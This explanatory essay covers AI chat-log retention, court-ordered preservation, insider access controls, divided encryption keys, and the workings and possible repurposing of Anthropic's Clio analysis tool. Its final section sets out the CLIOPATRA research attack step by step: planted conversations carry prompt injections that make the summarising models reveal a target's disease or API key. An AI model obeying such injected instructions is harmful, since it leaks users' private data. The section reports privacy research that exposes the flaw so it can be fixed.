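In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for two models. By November it had placed six models, from its Fable and Mythos families, under the 30-day rule. Its stopgap offer to eligible customers covers the Fable models, mainly for internal business applications, and does not mention Mythos.

A customer with zero retention but no special authorisation must give up zero retention to use these models. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes how an administrator selects one workspace, a separate area of the customer's account, switches on 30-day storage and accepts additional terms. Anthropic then starts storing new requests, usually immediately. The change can't apply to earlier requests because Anthropic did not store their text.

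Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers face a similar choice. To use Fable 5, they must turn on a setting that instructs AWS to retain their data and share it with the model's provider as that provider requires. Under Anthropic's published rule, this data stays with Amazon, so the setting permits more sharing than Anthropic describes.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* again defends the rule by citing attacks spread over several sessions and accounts. Such attacks are a good reason to keep text for some period, but they don't establish that the period must be 30 days or that Anthropic must hold the text. The company's own plan would let customers store it instead.

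*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on secret puzzles, also declined because it would have had to expose its private questions.

OpenAI reaffirmed zero retention for its most capable models in August 2026. However, its documentation allows exceptions even when there is no severe risk. With advance written notice, OpenAI may make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. It excludes those logs from human review unless the law requires otherwise, which suggests that a legal demand could make them readable.

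Even where it applies, zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. When a customer runs a request in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes so the customer's software can collect it. It may also cache encrypted intermediate results computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Some features, such as stored files and batch jobs, are not eligible for zero retention. Real-time classifiers still run under zero retention at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

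### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A copyright case has tested these promises. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted ChatGPT's past answers as possible evidence. In January 2025 the federal court in New York refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, according to Law360's *OpenAI*, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted.

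The publishers asked again, and this time Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence, agreed. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice (Wang, 2025). The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. If someone deleted a chat the next day, it would have disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy for the lawsuit.

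OpenAI asked for reconsideration. Three days after the first order, Wang (2025) denied the request in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, but without prejudice, so the company could try again. On 3 June OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented, and argued that nothing in the record justified such a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Stein upheld the order later that month (MediaPost, 2025). In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris warned other companies that develop or use AI of the risk of similarly broad demands.

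OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under zero retention. OpenAI does store Enterprise chats, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them. With zero retention, OpenAI had no text to preserve. A court order suspending deletion cannot recover text that a provider never stored. This order did not settle whether a court would require a provider to start storing it.

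An opinion essay on Common Dreams points out that organisations could buy a configuration that kept them outside the order, but people with ordinary monthly subscriptions could not.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The parties formalised this on 9 October, with some exceptions, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Deletion had been suspended for 136 days. Because there was a 30-day delay before erasure, up to 166 days of deleted material could have remained in storage. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it still held some user data from April to September. The order came only in May, but chats that users deleted in mid-April could still have been awaiting erasure at that point.

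In October 2025 OpenAI said that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It stored the remaining historical data separately from its other systems, and only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, solely to meet legal obligations. Some of that data came from chats that users had deleted, which were now protected by access rules instead of deletion.

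The publishers also wanted to examine logs, and on 5 January 2026 Stein affirmed an order requiring OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified logs. According to Common Dreams, he considered the users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phone calls are wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to a company that retained them in the ordinary course of business. By that reasoning, a provider's routine storage also weakens its users' argument for keeping their chats out of court.

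## Access controls and divided keys

If an operator stores readable text, or holds the keys to encrypted text, somebody inside the company can read it. The operator can limit who may read it, when and for what reason. It can also divide the key among several parties, so that none of them can decrypt anything alone.

### Controls inside the operator

Role-based access attaches permissions to jobs instead of people. A fraud investigator can open flagged conversations, while an engineer who repairs the storage system sees file sizes and error messages but no text. Somebody who changes jobs loses the old permissions. Operators can add further controls:

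| Control | How it works | What it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each case | A reviewer names a conversation and a reason, and a colleague approves | Browsing out of curiosity | A false reason that sounds plausible |
| Time-limited access | Permission lapses after, say, an hour | Use of forgotten or stolen permissions | Copying within the hour |
| Two-person rule | Two people must both act | One malicious insider | Two who collude, or whose boss instructs both |
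| Secure review room | Reviewers work on isolated computers and leave their phones outside | Copying in bulk | Memory, and exports that management approves |
| Hardware security module | A tamper-resistant device stores the key and decrypts internally | Theft of the key | Misuse by anyone allowed to send it decryption requests |

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, combines several access controls. Its authorised employees can read flagged prompts only on "Secure Access Workstations", and only after a team manager grants just-in-time approval. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* adds that reviewers fetch data with single queries, using request IDs, so they can't search a month of prompts for the word "strike". But Microsoft employs the managers who approve requests, and it could build another tool that allows such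 searches.

Anthropic requires a reason for each view. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* gives eligible business customers a record whenever an employee reads their covered content, coded as either "safety review" or "incident response". The feature does not restrict access, and it excludes consumer plans. A reviewer who wanted to read about a strike could enter "safety review", and the software could not detect that this was false.

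Some of these customers also manage their own encryption keys. Anthropic keeps these keys in memory for short periods, so the customer's key log may not show every time a person reads the customer's content. In rare cases, the company preserves content for an investigation and re-encrypts it outside the customer's key. The customer receives a notice but can no longer make that copy unreadable by withdrawing its key.

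None of these controls restrains the people who set them. Management can create a role called "labour relations analyst", approve every request from it and instruct two employees to satisfy the two-person rule. Each control would then work as designed, and the access log would show an authorised search. The same applies to Clio, because Anthropic decides which of its safety staff may trace a cluster to accounts.

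### When insiders misuse access

In 2013 George Ellard, inspector general of the US National Security Agency, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley about twelve substantiated cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers. In one, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. A review of the search records found this four days later. In another, a civilian employee listened to the phone calls of foreign women for about five years, which came out because one of the women, who worked for the US government, told a colleague that she suspected him. Most people whose chats an insider reads will never have reason to suspect it, so detection depends on somebody checking the records.

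In October 2026 OpenAI parted with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The finding came from an internal investigation, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*. The Wall Street Journal alleged that the researchers had shared confidential company material with an outside AI safety organisation that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. If so, the problem was what authorised people did with information after they obtained it, which a check at the moment of access can't control.

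Strict access rules also make it harder for an employee to show outsiders that management itself is misusing a log.

### Dividing a key

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a secret. Apple's photo scheme used the same idea to hide a key until thirty pictures matched. Suppose the key is 12, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic wraps around at 31, so 34 becomes 3.

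1. A dealer picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and forms f(x) = 12 + 5x + 3x².
2. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 20 and holder 2 receives f(2) = 3. The other three receive 23, 18 and 19.
3. The dealer erases the key and the formula.
4. Later, holders 1, 2 and 3 pool their shares and compute 3 · f(1) − 3 · f(2) + f(3) = 60 − 9 + 23 = 74, which wraps around to 12.

Any other three holders get the same result with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the key equals 20 plus holder 3's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, and each possibility gives a different key, so the two learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have.

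In Shamir's method, pooling the shares assembles the whole key on one computer. Whoever runs that computer can keep a copy and read everything else encrypted with that key.

Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder applies its share to the encrypted message and sends only the result, a partial decryption. In ElGamal encryption, for example, every encrypted message comes with a number *c*, and to read the message one needs cˢ, where *s* is the secret key. With the shares above, the first three holders send c²⁰, c³ and c²³, and the recipient combines them:

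(c²⁰)³ · (c³)⁻³ · c²³ = c⁷⁴ = c¹²

The exponents wrap around at 31 as before, because the system uses numbers for which c³¹ = 1. The recipient can now read this message but does not have the key. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from c²⁰ to the share, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with numbers of the size used in real systems. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that no dealer is needed.

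For a chat log, each conversation would have its own key, encrypted under the divided key, so the holders would open conversations one at a time. Divided keys therefore suit text that investigators rarely need. If automated systems had to compare every conversation with last week's, the holders would need to open the entire log every day, and their approval would restrict little. An operator could keep a few days of text in a working store for that comparison and seal everything older.

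### Three of five

The five key holders might be the provider's safety team, an auditing firm, a university, a digital rights group and a data protection authority. Any three of them can decrypt a conversation, so two dishonest holders can't do it on their own, and an investigation can go ahead even if two holders are absent.

If a divided key requires every holder's share, losing one share makes the key unusable. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for people who design such systems, had to nullify its online election for this reason. Decrypting the result required all three trustees, and one had irretrievably lost his share, as Schneier relates in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then moved to a system that requires only two of the three shares, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel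 Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share, and the losses are independent, the key becomes unusable with a probability of:

- 14.3% when all three of three must take part
- 0.7% when two of three must
- 0.1% when three of five must

Once three of the five shares are lost, the conversations are permanently unreadable. This amounts to early deletion for ordinary chats, but in an investigation it destroys evidence, including evidence that might clear a user whom the provider banned by mistake. The effect is the same if three holders refuse to cooperate. An operator might keep a complete spare key in a safe to prevent this, but the operator could then open the log alone.

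The independence assumption is much less plausible for coercion than for carelessness. If three holders are in one country, its government can order all three to decrypt, and may be able to forbid them to tell anyone. Against that government, five holders protect the log hardly better than one. A common employer causes the same problem. If three holders are departments of the provider, one instruction from management would open the log. Holders can also lose their independence later, if the provider buys the auditing firm or becomes the university's main sponsor.

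A builder should therefore count the separate governments, employers and funders that could compel the key holders. If there are five holders, none of these should be able to compel more than two. That is difficult to arrange if the holders include the provider, its auditor and its regulator, and all three are in the United States.

### Approving a request and checking it

A key holder that merely approves requests may see only a case number and a stated reason, which lets it confirm that the form is complete. In the extreme case, the holder can't tell what it is opening. *PRETTINESS* (2026), a proposal for managing personal credentials, includes a server that helps with decryption but receives the encrypted data in disguised form. This protects the user by preventing the server from learning which item the user is opening. If the key holders for a chat log worked this way, a provider could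 send them a union organiser's conversations labelled as a weapons case.

To judge the purpose of a request, a holder would need to see at least:

- which conversations the request covers, and how the provider selected them
- the rule that the user supposedly broke
- who will receive the text, and what they may do with it

Even then, a key holder may have to read the conversation to check whether the stated reason is true, so each holder who checks becomes another reader. Checking also takes time. The operator in the earlier example wrongly flagged 10,000 conversations a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take each holder 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time staff. Holders with fewer staff would soon approve requests without checking them.

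A quota is a simpler safeguard. If a key holder opens at most 50 conversations a day, nobody can search the whole log, and the key holder doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. But the quota doesn't protect a journalist whose conversations are among those 50.

Key holders face a similar difficulty when they are supposed to decrypt only statistics. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes three sites that fit a medical survival model on encrypted data, with estimates that matched the unencrypted calculation to within about two trillionths. The calculation itself needs no decryption, but recovering each total requires a partial decryption from every site. Holders who can together decrypt a total can also decrypt a single record encrypted under the same key, so each must verify which of the two it has received.

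Checks made at decryption do not control what happens to the text afterward. The recipient can copy it, search it or give it to someone else.

### Proposals for AI logs

As of late 2026, no AI provider appears to have publicly described dividing the keys to its users' chats among independent holders. The closest proposal is *TRUST* (2026), a design in which many auditors check the reasoning of AI systems. It encrypts each step of the reasoning separately and gives each auditor keys only to their assigned step and the steps immediately before it. A k-of-n scheme protects the distribution of the keys. The design's stated aim is to protect providers from rivals who might steal their proprietary reasoning, but a similar arrangement could protect users.

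*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes letting an outside service check an AI agent's planned actions in encrypted form, without holding a decryption key. Whoever chooses the service's reference data or model would still decide what counts as unsafe.

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, require the provider to declare each disclosure rather than get approval for it. Their software releases a user's data to the provider only after a separate ledger has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, which the user can inspect. In a demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an agent into sending out a user's secret, and the user found the transmission in the ledger and complained. A second agent then read the saved conversation inside the protected system, which releases its keys only to approved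 code, and told the provider the cause without revealing the secret. This method answers many questions that would otherwise require a reviewer to read the text. But the ledger can't block a request, and the paper explicitly excludes what recipients later do with the data.

Products that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 give the whole key to one outside party, the customer. In Private Safety Processing, which early customers were testing in August 2026, OpenAI staff see flagged content only if the customer chooses to share it. This is a form of outside approval. The customer can check a request to see content because it knows its own business, but its employees have no say in the decision.

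In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali also favours systems without routine human access, and lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. Somebody may need to read the text in these rare cases, and divided keys would suit them better than they would suit daily monitoring.

### Who can still search for the strike?

If a log is protected only by access controls, a curious engineer can't search it for talk of a strike, but management still can. Management has to change a role or approve a request first, but it can then search everything in storage, and its own staff may be the only people who know. Access controls therefore reduce the number of people at the operator who must be trusted, from everyone with a password to the few who assign permissions.

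If the operator divides the key among five independent holders, management also has to persuade three of them, at least two of whom work elsewhere, to unlock the sealed conversations. Nobody can then search those conversations alone or without outsiders knowing. Any three holders can still agree to unlock them for a bad reason, though, and management can monitor new prompts without the holders, because the operator can still copy or classify each prompt before the system seals it.

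## Aggregate usage analysis: how Clio works and what it can be switched to do

Aggregate analysis can answer questions such as how many users want help with schoolwork, without an analyst reading anyone's chats. In 2024, Anthropic built Clio to do this, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. The company also runs a version for safety work that has two privacy protections switched off, and its results can be traced to individual accounts.

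### From conversations to clusters

An analyst first chooses a sample of conversations, either at random or filtered by keyword or topic. As Anthropic describes it, Clio then works in five steps:

1. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Anthropic calls each question a facet. One facet might ask what task the user is working on. Ordinary code computes simpler ones, such as the number of messages.
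2. A small language model converts each written answer into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar answers.
4. Claude reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart.
5. Claude gathers related clusters under broader headings, and repeats this until only a few headings remain at the top.

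K-means begins with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance

D = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

where *x* is an embedding, μ(x) is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all embeddings. The analysts choose *k*, which can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps its values secret because a spammer who knew them could work out how much coordinated activity would stay too small to form its own cluster.

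The number of clusters shrinks by a constant factor from one level of headings to the next. With *L* levels, that factor is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)). With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters.

Anthropic illustrates the process with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. One user wanted a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. Clio put the request in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", then under a heading for social media content, and finally under digital marketing.

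The analyst sees the clusters as a map or a tree and can colour them by another facet. Colouring by language showed that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss care for the elderly. The analyst could compare any other two facets in the same way.

### What the four privacy layers protect

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. Claude has instructions to leave private details, such as names and places, out of its answers about each conversation.
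2. Clio drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Claude has similar instructions when it describes a cluster.
4. In a final audit, Claude reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

Anthropic regards formal guarantees such as differential privacy as hard to apply to free text, so it relied on tests. In one, a Claude model acting as auditor rated material from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (points to an individual) to 5 (contains no identifying detail). About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples.

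These ratings measure whether a text identifies somebody, not how sensitive its subject is. The auditor's instructions give a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5, which is reasonable because such a description could fit many people. But a cluster named "Plan a strike at a warehouse" would also pass. The four layers stop Clio from naming the people in a cluster, but the operator can still choose the subject. Anthropic acknowledges a related risk, that aggregate data could reveal something sensitive about a community without exposing any one member.

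Anthropic also tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages. Clio reconstructed the known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 84% on a second set, which covered harmful subjects, and Anthropic attributes the lower figure partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several subjects, where Claude tended to pick out the more harmful requests.

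All these tests date from 2024 and used Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they describe the original system.

### The version for safety work

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final audit. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, calls this "a different version of Clio". Anthropic can link the results to individual accounts, and it restricts access to a small number of authorised staff, who can open example conversations from a cluster with a feature called "traces".

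Anthropic's stated reason is that it needs to identify the accounts that break its rules. A minimum size that hides a small business from an analyst would also hide a small ring of fraudsters.

Besides the search-engine spam network, Anthropic describes two groups of accounts that it found with Clio and removed. In the first, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Anthropic does not generally remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. In the second, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

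The company also used Clio when it could not predict what would go wrong. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on conversations in which the model did so. Before that year's US general election it went through these steps:

1. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics, voting or the election, "even if only loosely".
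2. Clio clustered the conversations that got a yes.
3. Safety staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system.
4. Suspicious clusters led to further runs, some reading of conversations by staff and, where warranted, the removal of accounts.

Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Its published policy forbade this for every party, so the enforcement matched the rules. But campaigning is legal, and the company had sorted its users' chats by political content to find it. An operator that wanted to find strike organisers could run the same four steps with a different yes-or-no question.

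Clio can also improve other monitoring. Anthropic compared how concerning each cluster looked with how often its classifiers flagged the conversations in it, and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An operator could use the same method to find ways of discussing a strike that its new classifier had missed.

The two versions differ in their configurations and permissions. Clio processes raw conversations in a restricted environment, and staff with access to that environment can open the individual records in a cluster, while ordinary analysts cannot. Like other access controls, this restriction does not constrain management, which decides which version runs, on which conversations and for whom. An outsider could not tell which version had run.

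### The limit on geography

In 2024, Anthropic listed several safeguards against misuse of Clio, including access controls, retention limits, and the use of summaries instead of full conversations. It also wrote that Clio "does not support analysis based on geography".

Less than a year later, that limit no longer held for Anthropic's usage research. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) broke down a million Claude.ai conversations across more than 150 countries and every US state. It reported, for example, more use for financial services in Florida and for information technology in California. Anthropic also opened a website where anyone can look up a state or an occupation. Its next report (Anthropic, 2026) continued the breakdowns, and the company used the same data for a brief about India alone.

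Anthropic may add the location in a separate step outside Clio. Either way, its analysts can now compare topics by place, which the 2024 limit seemed to rule out.

The same report also extended the analysis to business customers, on whom the 2024 paper had published no results. Appel and colleagues analysed a large share of the traffic that companies send through Anthropic's API.

Neither change was repurposing in the sense used here. Anthropic had justified Clio as a way to understand AI's effects on society, the new statistics serve that end, and the company announced them openly. Still, Anthropic could reverse one of the named safeguards against misuse on its own. Location also makes aggregate data more useful for other aims. If an employers' association learned that talk of strikes had tripled in one state, it would know where to act without knowing any user's name.

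### A new use needs only a new question

Clio can be repurposed without changing its software. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic measured users' skill, Claude's success and the purpose of each conversation by asking Claude new questions about transcripts.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three groups of external researchers write the questions for studies of its usage data. It believes these were the first public, independent studies that external researchers had run on an AI company's own usage data. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May.

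| Group | Data | Subject | Early finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | Claude.ai | How people share work with AI | More than half of conversations delegated consequential tasks |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | Claude.ai | How people feel while using Claude | Users were more positive when Claude was warm |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | How much time AI saves | Newer models appeared to save more |

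The same tool that had sorted conversations by topic was now estimating people's emotions. It was also cheap to run. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, including $45 for Claude's answers to the facet question. At that rate, a run on a sample of 250,000 costs about $122. Using Clio to answer one new question about all 300 million conversations in the 30-day log from the earlier example would cost about $146,000, which is little for an operator of that size.

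In the pilot, people were the main obstacle to a bad question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the reviews:

1. Each group submitted a proposal with its facets. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped to phrase them and assessed the legal risk.
2. Anthropic ran the facets on WildChat, where the groups could check Claude's answers against the actual conversations.
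3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
4. Anthropic ran the study on its own servers, so the groups never had access to the conversations.
5. Staff read every cluster before handing over the results. They redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study. Where a cluster described misuse, they withheld it only if it explained how users had got round Anthropic's safeguards.
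6. The groups wrote up their findings, and Anthropic checked how they described the methods and data.

The contracts allowed Anthropic to review only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

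A group that asked which users were organising a strike would probably have failed at the first, third and fifth steps. But every reviewer in those steps worked for Anthropic, so they could protect users against the research groups but do little against an instruction from their own management. Anthropic says it holds its internal research to the same privacy and legal standards. Its staff can revise a question many times over several weeks, which was impractical for the outside groups because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The company's published privacy threat model excludes its internal use of the tool.

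The results also went to Anthropic's Safeguards team, with which the company shares aggregate data as standard practice when Anthropic Insights turns up violations of its rules. The data contains no conversations or account names, but the team could turn a cluster description into a screening question for the safety version, whose results can be traced to accounts. Anthropic does not report having done this with the pilot's results. If the team did this, a study of how people feel or work could lead to action against some of the people studied, even though the researchers had seen only percentages.

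### When Claude has to give an answer

A new question is easy to ask, but the answers may be wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if a facet requires one. In its example of a facet about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that somebody who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity.

Questions about bad behaviour are especially prone to this. Clio's prompts state a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to name a problem even where there is hardly one. For example, ordinary legal guidance can end up in a cluster about "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. The accuracy figures from 2024 don't rule out such errors,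 because Anthropic measured them on topics and never validated judgements of emotion or behaviour.

Researchers can guard against unsupported answers by allowing "not applicable" as a response and treating the clusters as leads to investigate. Such answers do more harm if somebody acts on them. An employer who asked how loyal each user was to the company would get an answer for everyone, including people who had only asked for a recipe. The privacy protections make these errors harder to catch because an analyst who sees only clusters can't check them against the conversations.

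### OpenAI's fixed labels

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) gave language models less freedom by having them choose labels from fixed lists. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and the models then labelled each message using the ten messages before it as context. The lists ranged from two entries (work and not work) to 333. No researcher saw the text. The sample excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18.

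A fixed label can't repeat a secret from the chat, as a badly written cluster description might, but the method finds only what someone thought to put on the list. It is no harder to repurpose than Clio, because an operator could add a label for talk of strikes with a few more words in a prompt. The labels also apply to single messages, so if the operator kept the link to accounts, the labels would sort users more directly than clusters do.

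OpenAI accepted stricter limits for one part of the study, which compared how people in different jobs use ChatGPT. An outside vendor held employment data on about 130,000 users in a data clean room, a system that combines two parties' records without showing either party the other's. A committee of six co-authors and then the data partner had to approve each query. Only results that covered at least 100 users could leave the clean room, and the vendor deleted the data after the study.

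OpenAI needed its partner's approval to run a new query on the employment data, so this arrangement did restrain management. Anthropic's pilot gave no outsider a comparable veto over the company's own queries.

OpenAI has also since extended its research to ChatGPT Enterprise, a business plan that its earlier study excluded. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations by job type and seniority, and sorted about half of them by task. The researchers published only aggregate results and did not manually review the messages. The job titles appear to come from the workplace accounts, in which case OpenAI could link them to messages without asking a vendor. An employer with access to the same linked data could see which departments were asking about labour law.

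### Does finding unknown misuse require Clio?

Anthropic's main argument for Clio is that tests before release catch only the problems somebody anticipated. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can reveal a pattern that nobody searched for. Anthropic calls such insights "difficult or impossible to obtain through other means". It adds that clustering tools are already widespread, and that publishing the design helps set norms for their use.

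The spam network is good evidence for this, because the abuse became visible only when Clio compared many accounts. The other cases are weaker evidence. A program searching for repeated prompt structures might have found the role-play accounts, although Anthropic says several of the networks would have evaded simple text matching. Resellers generate unusual traffic that an operator can detect by counting requests. In the election case, Anthropic had chosen the subject in advance, and only the particular harms were unknown. The paper does not compare Clio with other detection methods on the same traffic, so the cases show that Clio finds such misuse, but not that other tools would miss it.

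Clio can also miss the cases where the stakes may be highest. Anthropic says it is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. An operator still needs classifiers to catch one person who asks for help with a weapon.

Even if the argument for discovery is right, it does not show that the operator has to switch off the privacy layers. The spam and role-play clusters were large and included many accounts, so they would probably have met the minimum sizes, which Anthropic does not publish. Only the resale case, which involved "several accounts", seems likely to have fallen below them.

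A builder could therefore search for unknown misuse with all four privacy layers on, and encrypt the link from clusters to accounts under a key split among several holders. To trace a suspicious cluster, the safety team would show the key holders its description and the rule its members seemed to have broken. The holders could refuse to trace a cluster about labor strikes, and they would not need to read anyone's chats to do so. The search would miss small rings of abusers. The split key would also restrain management only if the conversations were sealed too, because an operator that holds readable text with account names attached can run a second copy of the tool without involving the key holders.

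## Attacks and audits that test aggregate summaries

When Anthropic tested Clio in 2024, it measured how often the summaries accidentally identified someone. Two tests in 2026 examined what people could extract deliberately. In one, academics added conversations to their own copy of Clio and recovered secrets from other conversations in it. In the other, privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried to identify real users from the finished results alone and failed.

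### Planting conversations around a target

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) combines two known techniques, poisoning and prompt injection. Poisoning adds data to a system to influence its results. Prompt injection hides instructions to a language model in text that the model is only supposed to process.

Suppose an attacker knows that a 42-year-old male colleague has told Claude about his chest pains, and wants to learn what illness he has. The attack would go like this:

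1. The attacker writes a conversation about a 42-year-old man with chest pains, so that its embedding lies close to the colleague's.
2. The conversation includes an instruction to the model that answers Clio's facet question, telling it to repeat the attacker's wording exactly.
3. That wording contains a second instruction, for the model that later describes the cluster. It asks the model to mention any medical history in the group.
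4. If Clio drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 copies.
5. The attacker reads the published descriptions and looks for a man of 42 with chest pains.

The attacker can exploit the minimum cluster size, which is meant to hide individuals. Clio drops a cluster of 49 planted conversations but publishes it if the colleague's conversation brings the total to 50. A published cluster therefore suggests that the colleague is in it, and only his conversation contains a medical history that the summary could reveal. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so the attacker may need dozens of accounts too.

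### What the attack recovered

The researchers ran Clio's published prompts outside Anthropic's servers, on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public chat collection. They also had Claude write 100 conversations about invented patients, each with one of 47 diseases, and attacked only these, adding them to the WildChat conversations one at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as well as the list of diseases, the minimum cluster size of 50 and the models in use. A language model then read the published cluster descriptions and guessed the patient's disease.

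Annamalai and colleagues repeated the experiment with four families of models doing Clio's work:

| Share of the 100 targets | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease still present in the facet answer | 73% | 39% | 51% | 49% |
| Planted conversations joined the target's cluster | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Attacker named the right disease | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |

The last row includes lucky guesses. Claude guessed the disease correctly for 22% of the patients from age, gender and symptom alone, and the attacker fell back on such a guess whenever the descriptions didn't help. The summaries therefore added 17 percentage points to the attacker's accuracy with Claude models.

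A more cautious attacker answers only when a description clearly matches the target and names a disease. With Claude models, this attacker abstained on 83% of targets and was right about all the others. A blackmailer would probably prefer these results to the 39%, because correct answers are of little use to someone who can't tell which ones are correct.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, "up to 65% of cases" with nearly 100% precision (the share of answers that are correct). That figure comes from the cautious variant with Qwen models, where the attacker abstained on 35% of targets and got 98.4% of the rest right. The equivalent figure for Claude models is 17%. The lower figure is the better guide to Anthropic's system because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, although the researchers replaced one of the original Claude models because it was no longer available.

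A disease is partly guessable, so the researchers also tested a secret that nobody could guess. They invented 100 programming conversations, each containing a random 24-character API key, which works like a password for software. The attacker knew the company and the type of app. With Claude models, the attack recovered 56% of the keys, and in all the remaining cases the key was already missing from the facet answer. The invented users had asked for the key to appear unchanged, which may have helped it survive, but the model still copied those keys despite Clio's instructions to leave out identifying information and proper nouns.

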